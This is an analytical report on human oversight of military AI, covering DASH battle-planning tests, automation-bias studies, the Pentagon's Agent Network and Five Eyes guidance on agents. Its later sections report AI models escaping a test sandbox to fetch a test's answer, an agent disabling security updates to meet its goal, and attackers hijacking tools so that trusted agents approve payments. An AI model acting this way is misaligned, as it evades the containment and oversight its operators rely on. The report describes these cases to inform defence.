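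The United States eventually agreed to pay $61.8 million in compensation but did not admit liability, according to The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*. No individual was punished. The inquiry identified people who had passed on false reports or failed to check them, but their superiors excused them because of the pressure they were under. The case was therefore not a true responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine did.

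After the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) attributes the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's own IFF. The British board accepted that failure as one of eight factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery, its software or its rules. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

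The Ministry of Defence's published recommendations dealt with equipment, planning and liaison rather than individuals. Britain began fitting a new IFF system to all its Tornados, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In a statement on both Patriot shootdowns, the US Army expressed regret and said it was changing the Patriot system's hardware, software and tactics.

### More authority for the operator

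Fogarty wanted the Navy to train crews for combat among civilian aircraft, for instance by flying some target drones the way airliners fly in live missile exercises. He also recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. He wanted a stronger air-warfare coordinator on the Vincennes, where an inexperienced officer had held that post during the battle. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm any report that changes the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

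The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. But more authority alone would have done little in either case, because Rogers and the Patriot crew already had the power to hold fire. They lacked time and a second source of information that they trusted.

The Tornado's path was about to change, and the British board believed that the software would then probably have reclassified it. A short delay would probably have saved the two airmen, but it could have led to the Patriot crew's deaths if the symbol on the screen had represented a real anti-radiation missile.

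## The US Air Force's tests of machine-made battle plans

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that gives its officers whole plans to judge, whereas the Patriot crews had to judge one label on a screen at a time. In one test, the software gave officers thousands of plans in an hour. The Air Force calls these tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They have shown that software can plan much faster than people, but they have barely addressed how well people can check its plans.

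The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a mission. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports that the Air Force breaks command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each DASH event in 2025 covered one of the 13. Of the four decisions in the convoy example, the software helps with planning and assigning tasks, while people still decide the goal and the final act.

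DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how an event runs. Battle managers first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools, as a baseline. Over two weeks, programmers from companies and the military watch them, write software and improve it using their feedback. The battle managers then fight a similar battle with the software's help. By then they have also had two weeks of practice, which could account for some of the improvement.

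| Event | Decision tested | Who wrote the software | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can we do about this object? | Four companies, one military team | US and Canadian personnel |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits this target? | Six companies, one military team | US personnel |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What is the full course of action? | Six companies, one military team | US, Canadian and British personnel |
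| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Six companies, one military team | US Air Force and Space Force |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions against targets, and courses of action | Company and military teams | US Air Force and Space Force |

### Fast plans with subtle errors

In DASH 1, the software had to identify which actions, from striking a target to resupplying a friendly unit, were possible, permissible and desirable. Teams with software decided seven times faster on average than people alone, according to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the same error rate, it also produced about three times as many wrong solutions.

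In DASH 2, software allocated tasks by matching weapons to targets. The software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at sixteen-fold. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, told reporters that the software made ten plans in about eight seconds, while people made three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times faster per plan. The two figures are so far apart that the officials were probably describing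 different tools or measurements. The software was clearly faster, but neither figure predicts how much time a real headquarters would save.

Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked. In one example he gave, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such a plan can look complete, with a real target and an available aircraft. To spot the mistake, a reviewer has to know how the sensor works and what the weather is.

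In some of the tests, the Air Force had not given the software any weather data, but an officer would have thought of the weather anyway. Mistakes like this can be easy to fix once somebody finds them. For example, one company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to over 90% by changing a single algorithm. Claude blamed the short coding time and expected a real system to take longer to build, but he still wanted a person to check every plan for the foreseeable future.

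### 97% against 48%

In DASH 3, the software had to build a whole course of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and pressed the planners to solve them within an hour. Most participants had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

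The data were unfamiliar too. Real performance figures for weapons are classified, so the organisers used unclassified approximations that companies could work with. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company with the winning tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep repeating this work as the data changed.

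The comparison is also between the best tool and people as a group. The Air Force's account does not identify the companies or give scores for the other tools, so the typical tool may have done much worse. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 decisions in battle management, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The organisers also had to introduce bad weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so DASH 3 was a weak test of the fault Claude had described.

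These caveats weaken the 97% figure more than the 48% figure. People in real wars are also tired and face unfamiliar problems, and the test problems were new to the software too. If officers can produce a valid plan only about half the time, it is far from obvious that they will recognise an invalid one. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, but the published results do not include how many faulty plans the officers caught.

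Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a participant in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop afterwards that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). He valued the software because it suggested options he would not have considered, though those are also the options he would find hardest to check.

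### Three programs in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force tested the three decisions together in a larger event called MASH. One program recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons, and a third added the supporting aircraft and timing. Each simulation used programs from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier, but could complete five or six with the software (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one participant's estimate, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

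Errors also build up when programs are joined together. If each of the three is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An officer who sees only the final plan may find the weapon suitable and the route sensible, and miss that the first program should never have recommended a strike.

In a further DASH event in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund wants future events to pose problems with no perfect answer, which would be more realistic but would make it harder to agree on what counts as a valid plan. A related series, Capstone, tests tools closer to service, such as the Maven targeting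 system, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025).

### Six plans out of 300

Commanders often answer worries about such software by saying that a person decides at the end of the process. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post in which Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot.

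The output of DASH 2 shows how little of the planning such a decision might cover. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each plan can check 120 of the 6,000 plans in an hour, or 2%. With about 20 problems, that is six of the 300 plans for each. Checking them all would take one officer 50 hours. Thirty seconds is also very little time to notice that an infrared weapon will not work through cloud. At two minutes a plan, the officer would check 30 plans in an hour, or 0.5%.

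Ohlund said that the DASH 2 software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The officer would therefore choose six by starting at the top of the list, not at random, and the software would in effect have rejected the other 294.

Human staffs also reject most options before they brief a commander, who would not want to hear 300 of them. Ohlund says the software should, like a good staff officer, prepare a "menu of decisions" for the general. But a general can ask a staff officer what the staff left out and why, and may know that this officer tends to favour bold plans. To rank plans, software has to convert a written paragraph of the commander's intent into criteria it can score, and a commander who has not seen how it does this cannot tell which plans it will rank low.

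Suppose the convoy captain wants the trucks at the depot by dusk with as little danger to villagers as possible, and the software ranks 300 routes mainly by arrival time. The top six plans might all use the same road through a village and differ only slightly in speed and spacing. A route along a dry riverbed would get the trucks there twenty minutes later, still before dusk, but might rank fortieth. The captain can refuse all six plans, but will choose the riverbed only after thinking of it independently or scrolling far down the list.

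In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes the "triage trap" from automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the officer never sees the better option, so training people to be sceptical of recommendations will not reveal it. Talbert wants military doctrine to require that software show competing options and its own uncertainty, even when this takes longer, with exceptions for cases such as missile defence. His article offers an argument and a few examples, but no measurements.

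If 30% of plans are faulty and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all six are faulty is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400, so six plans may be enough. But plans from one program share its flaws. If the program ignores cloud cover, it may recommend infrared weapons in all six plans and in the other 294. In the worst case, 30% of the problems, or six out of 20, would have no valid plan. Reading more of the program's plans would not help then, but one plan from a different program or a human planner might.

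A headquarters could test the ranking fairly easily by mixing a few low-ranked plans with the top six, hiding the ranks and asking experienced officers to choose. If they often preferred the low-ranked plans, the software's ranking would not reflect the commander's intent.

A large supply of plans may also lead to more attacks. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not prepare every possible strike. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, imagines human analysts who find 100 targets a year and software that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Even if every target were lawful, the destruction could be far greater. He presents this as theory, without data. Still, Ohlund welcomed DASH 2's output because it would let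 commanders carry out several attacks at once.

### Whether officers trust the machine too much

An officer who sees a faulty plan may still approve it because of automation bias. Two recent studies of military personnel found less of this bias than many legal and ethical scholars assume.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst and sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who took the same test in 2022.

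In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The totals behind these percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that the chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

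Cadets did much better than the public, but still accepted about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. People had also become more used to AI in the three years between the two surveys.

The study also reports that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Rejecting correct information can be just as deadly. The Vincennes crew had the airliner's true altitude on their consoles but believed otherwise. However, the 44.4% figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because it counts people who kept their first answer. The number of trials suggests that many of them had already agreed with the advice.

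Stronger evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who conducted what appears to be the same study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that more detailed information removed the difference. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

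These experiments are hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent very little time on each target from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong about this. But people may also behave differently when they know researchers are studying their judgement than they do on a long shift with a queue of targets. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show how an officer's attention changes after several hours.

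More accurate software may make that officer's job harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If 30% of plans were faulty, an officer who checks 120 an hour would see 36 faulty ones in that time and have good reason to stay alert. If 3% were faulty, as with the best tool in DASH 3, the officer would see one about every 17 minutes and might have stopped looking for faults by the time it appeared.

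Explanations can help, but they can also make people more confident in a bad plan. The DASH 2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which reassured the battle managers. Research that Kahn and colleagues review suggests that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation that compares a weapon's range with the distance to the target may be correct and persuasive but omit cloud cover.

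The two studies weaken the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends, but they do not show that a human check is enough. The West Point cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice, an advantage that a reviewer of machine-made plans may lack. Talbert proposes a milder version of this, in which targeting software would hide its confidence score until the officer had recorded a first judgement. For the most dangerous strikes, a headquarters could go further and have an officer sketch a plan before opening the software's list. That would use some of the time the software saves, but it would give the officer something to compare the list with.

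## The Pentagon's Agent Network

Unlike the DASH tests, which used simulated battles, Agent Network is meant for real headquarters. Its agents search intelligence and operational data for developments that a commander may want to act on. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched the programme on 25 June 2026 and said it does not choose or strike targets by itself. Even so, the software strongly influences which targets a commander considers.

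### From strategy memo to launch

The programme began with the Department of War's (2026) January AI strategy, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader. One of them, Agent Network, covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Users had to demonstrate each project within six months, and the launch came two weeks before that deadline.

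Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour follows its users' intentions. He wants new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and officials must remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification.

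The department already had a programme for the planning part of this work. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced Thunderforge, with Scale AI as the lead contractor and the US commands for the Pacific and Europe as the first users. Its agents were to help staffs draft plans for a whole theatre of war and test them in simulations. Agent Network starts earlier in the process, with the intelligence from which a staff learns that it needs a plan.

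### What the agents do

According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the work with the Pacific, European and Southern (Latin America) regional commands.

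Perez, who covered the launch for the news site MeriTalk, writes that units will share agents on a common network instead of each building its own tools. The first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which Perez does not define. The term could mean predicting where a known missile launcher will go next, or predicting which people or buildings will become targets. The second use would be much harder to reconcile with the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives.

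The department named two contractors. Palantir supplies the command software behind the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command already used by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In the public demonstrations that CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes, a user picks a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the 2026 war with Iran.

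The other contractor, Lumbra, is a start-up founded in 2025 by a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer. In *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community*, Wheatley (2026) gives the company's account of its software, which assigns tasks to agents running on different AI models. One component traces each claim an agent makes to its original source so a specialist can check it. Another links findings from different datasets and tags them by sensitivity. A third tests agents before deployment and monitors them afterwards.

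The launch statement does not explain how agents on the network discover one another or who can remove one. Lumbra's sensitivity tags might have an effect similar to the NATO design's power to hide agents. If a tag prevents an agent from reading a dataset, the agent will prepare options as if those data did not exist. The commander would need a warning that data were missing, but not necessarily access to the data.

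In November the office that leads the programme became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the renamed office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had done. Agent Network illustrates why they asked. The launch statement promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but results are hard to find in public. Without those results, outsiders cannot judge how often the options are wrong or how often commanders reject them.

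### What the assurance leaves to software

The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This wording echoes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Of the four decisions in the convoy example, commanders still make the first and the last, setting the goal and deciding whether to act. The agents do much of the work in between, and the options they produce depend on what they look for, what they leave out and how they rank the rest.

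Someone has to tell the agents which developments to report. Agents told to search for missile launchers will fill the screen with them. A commander could also have the agents search for reasons to hold fire, such as families moving into a building on the target list, but only if someone thinks to set up that search.

The choice of what to leave out may come down to a single setting. In the US Army's Ivy Sting exercises in Colorado, a division trained AI models to examine sensor data and "nominate" targets, and the commander then decided whether to fire, according to Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Suppose sensors record 2,000 vehicles in a day, 20 of them missile launchers. These figures are invented, but any detector faces the same trade-off:

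| Setting | Launchers nominated | Other vehicles nominated | Launchers missed | Time to review at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 30 | 5 | 1.5 hours |
| Loose | 19 | 400 | 1 | 14 hours |

A busy headquarters would choose the strict setting, and the commander would never hear about five launchers. A person approves every strike under both settings, so the assurance holds, but the strict setting creates the triage trap that Talbert describes. Lumbra's source tracing would not help, because it applies to the claims agents make, not to what they omit.

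Ranking matters most when the commander has little time. Suppose a launcher is parked 200 metres from a clinic. A jet with a large bomb is four minutes away, and a drone with a small missile is eleven minutes away. A list sorted by time to strike puts the jet first, while one sorted by expected civilian harm puts the drone first. The commander can choose either, but may not read past the first line if he or she believes the launcher is about to fire. CSIS gives time, distance and fuel as examples from the demonstrations, and the working system may well use other criteria. Whoever picks the default order is still making a judgement that the people who plan an attack are legally expected to make.

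### The case for faster and fuller information

Cameron Stanley, who runs the lead office, argues that Agent Network improves human judgement by giving commanders better information sooner. At a conference in September, he said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Defense One reports that he called the department's traditional way of working "the most risky course of action". According to the launch statement, the programme will also prioritise reducing collateral risk.

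The Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns give this argument some support, since quick access to correct data might have prevented both. Software can also take over tedious work. Army officials told Heininger that they want AI to sort the growing volume of data so that soldiers can concentrate on their main tasks.

But the gain depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. Suppose a staff needs 50 minutes to gather information on a target and the commander needs ten to judge it, so together they handle one target an hour. If agents cut the gathering to one minute, the commander could spend 59 minutes judging that target more carefully. The headquarters could instead handle five targets an hour with the same ten minutes of judgement each, or thirty with one minute each and less care over every strike.

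Hegseth's strategy favours the faster options. It requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy and how long operations take when people use them. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use the systems and on their "mission impact". If a commander spent the saved hour thinking, Agent Network would look slow in these reports. The strategy does not require a count of refused options, which Richard and colleagues recommend as a check.

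Others doubt the technology itself. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only so much computing for each fragment of text it processes, so it must produce made-up answers when a task needs more. This objection is weaker for agents than for plain chatbots, because agents can work in many steps and pass calculations to ordinary programs. Illia Pashkov, who edits The Agent Times, thinks the speed is real and says he has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries about a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

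### Who keeps track of the agents

A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent is performing is a major challenge. The outlet paraphrased the official as saying that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network and was describing the whole department, where offices and teams are starting to use many kinds of agents.

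Most of the agents that staff build themselves are on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI tools. In spring 2026 the portal added Agent Designer, a Google product that lets any of the department's three million personnel create an agent without writing code and share it with colleagues, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. An official told Breaking Defense that personnel had built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and used them 1.1 million times (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). The latest figure, more than half a million agents, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page that Google sponsored.

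In April, people used these agents about 180,000 times a week, an average of fewer than two uses per agent. Some popular agents may account for thousands of those uses, so many others were probably idle. An idle agent does no harm by itself, but a colleague may find it months later and not know who built it or what it was for.

The agents on GenAI.mil were cleared only for unclassified tasks in April, and a person is supposed to review their output. Some of that output still feeds into operations. One popular use is drafting staff estimates, which set out what a unit would need for an operation. If an agent gets the fuel requirement wrong and the reviewing officer misses it, the error enters the plan well before anyone considers a target.

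Staff also have reasons to skip the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said the department had lost "some really, really good people" in a resignation programme and that those who stayed were under pressure to use the tools. He praised the results, including a report to Congress that its writers called their best in five years, but doubted anyone would find hard measures of all the efficiency gains.

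The department evidently counts its agents and how often people use them. Officials told Breaking Defense that the agents' security authorisation sets clear boundaries, and that a test team was working out how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work involving AI. A security authorisation covers how a system handles information, and gives a commander little basis for judging whether a particular agent's estimates are correct. The officials did not say who, if anyone, is accountable for each agent.

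Checking half a million agents for 15 minutes each would take 125,000 hours, or about 62 people working full-time for a year. If the department replaced the underlying models every month and repeated the check each time, it would need about 750 people. An organisation of three million could staff that, so a brief check of every agent is not impossible. Fifteen minutes is enough to find out what an agent is for and who owns it, but probably too little to find subtle errors. Checking agents individually would also miss faults that appear only when they work together. The department could start with the agents that have the most users or the widest access, but it would first need the kind of registry that security agencies in the Five Eyes countries recommend.

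GenAI.mil and Agent Network are separate projects, so a badly built agent for drafting reports does not show that the targeting agents are also badly built. The projects may become more alike, though. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in September that the department would also put the latest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. Mazol said GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users, about half a million of whom seemed to use it almost every day. Within days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official.

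### Directing agents as subordinates

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), published by War on the Rocks, argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, whereas the concern about governance assumes they are tools that somebody must list and inspect. Agents would belong to a unit, qualify for particular missions and act on the commander's intent even when they lose contact. The human commander would be responsible for every risk, because an agent cannot be held accountable.

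Nichols would qualify agents for each task separately, since success at a hard task does not guarantee success at an easy one. He points to test results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

His own experience with agents comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has run dozens of them on computers in his basement to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. This shows that one person can direct many agents by stating an intent, but a mistake there costs him only some money. He also wants commanders to build trust by watching how agents perform when cut off from command. It is sensible to test this in an exercise, but Blue-17's removal of a friendly agent suggests that finding out in combat would be dangerous.

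The CSIS proposal for smaller staffs starts with the officers, while Nichols is more concerned with who commands the agents than with how many officers remain. Army Cyber Command has gone further in its plans. Lawrence reported in October that it had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts. All three ideas leave fewer people to check more work. A small staff could manage this if it kept officers whose main job was to look for what the agents had missed, but those posts would be easy to cut because they slow everyone else down.

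Nichols's qualification records also conflict with Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release. A record applies to the model that was tested, and its replacement may be better overall but worse at an important task. Nichols wants units to run models they control, which would let them keep a qualified model until its successor passes the same tests. However, they might then be fighting with an older model than the enemy's.

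These records could also make it fairer to hold a commander responsible. Suppose an agent leaves a clinic off a map and a strike kills patients. If its record showed that it had missed clinics in two of twenty trials, the commander had a warning and should have ordered a separate check. If headquarters had replaced the model the week before without sending a new record, whoever ordered the change would bear much of the blame.

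## The Five Eyes guidance on registering and supervising agents

On 1 May 2026, eight weeks before the Pentagon launched Agent Network, six government cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their thirty-page document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

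The National Security Agency, one of the guidance's two US authors, is part of the Department of War. The guidance names defence among the sectors where agents already operate, and NSA (2026) encouraged defence organisations to adopt the safeguards. Few people would call finding targets for commanders a low-risk task, so Agent Network seems to go against the advice of the department's own agency. However, the guidance is not binding, and its safeguards for "high stakes actions" suggest that its authors expected some users to go beyond low-risk tasks.

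The agencies put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature, whereas Hegseth's January strategy had treated slowness as the greater danger.

The guidance mainly concerns agents built on large language models. NATO's cyber-defence agents and the drones in the auction do not need a language model, but its advice on identity, permissions and records applies equally to them.

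### Five kinds of risk

The agencies group the dangers under five headings and illustrate each with examples from ordinary organisations:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Developers set the system up insecurely | A customer-support agent keeps using permissions from start-up after an attacker takes over one of its components |
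| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connections between agents turn a small fault into a large one | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents process a payment, and nobody can tell which one made the mistake |

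These examples are invented, but a real case of the behaviour risk soon followed. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution to the test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which described the incident in July, stressed that it did not reflect normal use. Still, the models escaped an environment meant to contain them, and the agencies recommend isolating agents as a safeguard.

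### A trusted agent doing an attacker's work

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases. It gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments through carefully written requests. These actions trigger no alerts because the agent has permission to take them.

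Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", where a program with authority acts for someone who has none. Detection takes longer because the logs correctly record that the purchasing agent approved the payment. A digital signature has the same weakness, since it proves which agent acted but not who induced it.

The captured drone in the auction did something similar when its false bid for the jamming task moved drone A to the strike. The agencies would limit such damage by giving each agent only the access its task requires and rechecking its authority before each sensitive action. Drone A, for example, could have permission to strike only one target during one hour, regardless of the auction's result.

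### Agents that pass on each other's errors

Another scenario involves agents that plan, look up information and carry out tasks. It unfolds as follows:

1. A small coordination flaw makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand one another unclear tasks.
2. The extra messages strain the system until parts of it fail.
3. Some agents produce made-up results, and the next agents accept them as true.
4. One agent chooses a harmful outside tool, which sends instructions back into the system and takes over another agent.
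5. The other agents trust the captured one, so false information spreads and sensitive data leak.

The first three steps can happen without an attacker, and messages can multiply quickly. If every unclear task led an agent to create two more, one fault would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new tasks in the tenth round. On a battlefield, jamming could start the same process. An agent might mistake a lost message for a failed task and replan, and the extra traffic would then cause more messages to be lost.

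The agencies recommend limits on the resources an agent can use, controls on handoffs, and barriers that keep a failure within one group of agents. In combat, a limit that stops runaway replanning could also block a necessary new plan after the enemy shoots down three drones at once.

### Why a complete log may not show who decided

After a failure, an investigator has to find the decisive mistake before asking which person caused it or should have prevented it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, but they explain why it may be hard to use. Each agent handles only part of the job and may start further tasks or create new agents without an operator noticing. The records are long and repetitive, and tools may act outside the monitored system. Rerunning the system may not help, because the same instructions can lead to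 different actions.

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues tested how well software could find the decisive mistake in records of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

Newer models do better but still often miss the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the same collection. On the longer records, Anthropic's Opus 5 identified the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 of these records, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap between identifying the agent and identifying the step matters for accountability because, if a planning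 agent made forty decisions, a commander may be responsible for one and the software's supplier for another.

Failures are easier to trace when the log records what each agent received as well as what it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with both recorded. Its main method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with the full record, but in 17% with only the agents' outputs. Letting the software re-run parts of the job raised the figure to 33%. These tests supplied the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy with the full record fell from 30% to 26%. An inquiry into a military strike may have no agreed correct answer to start from.

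Records of who handed what to whom seem especially useful. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces handoffs and repeated content backwards. In four tests, it found the right step slightly more often than the most accurate rival method and processed 66% to 90% less text. A short entry such as "14:02, B accepted the strike from A" might therefore help an investigator more than pages of an agent's reasoning.

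Human experts also disagree about which agent made the mistake. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently mark the faulty steps in 289 records. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The specialists disagreed about what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web before writing a program.

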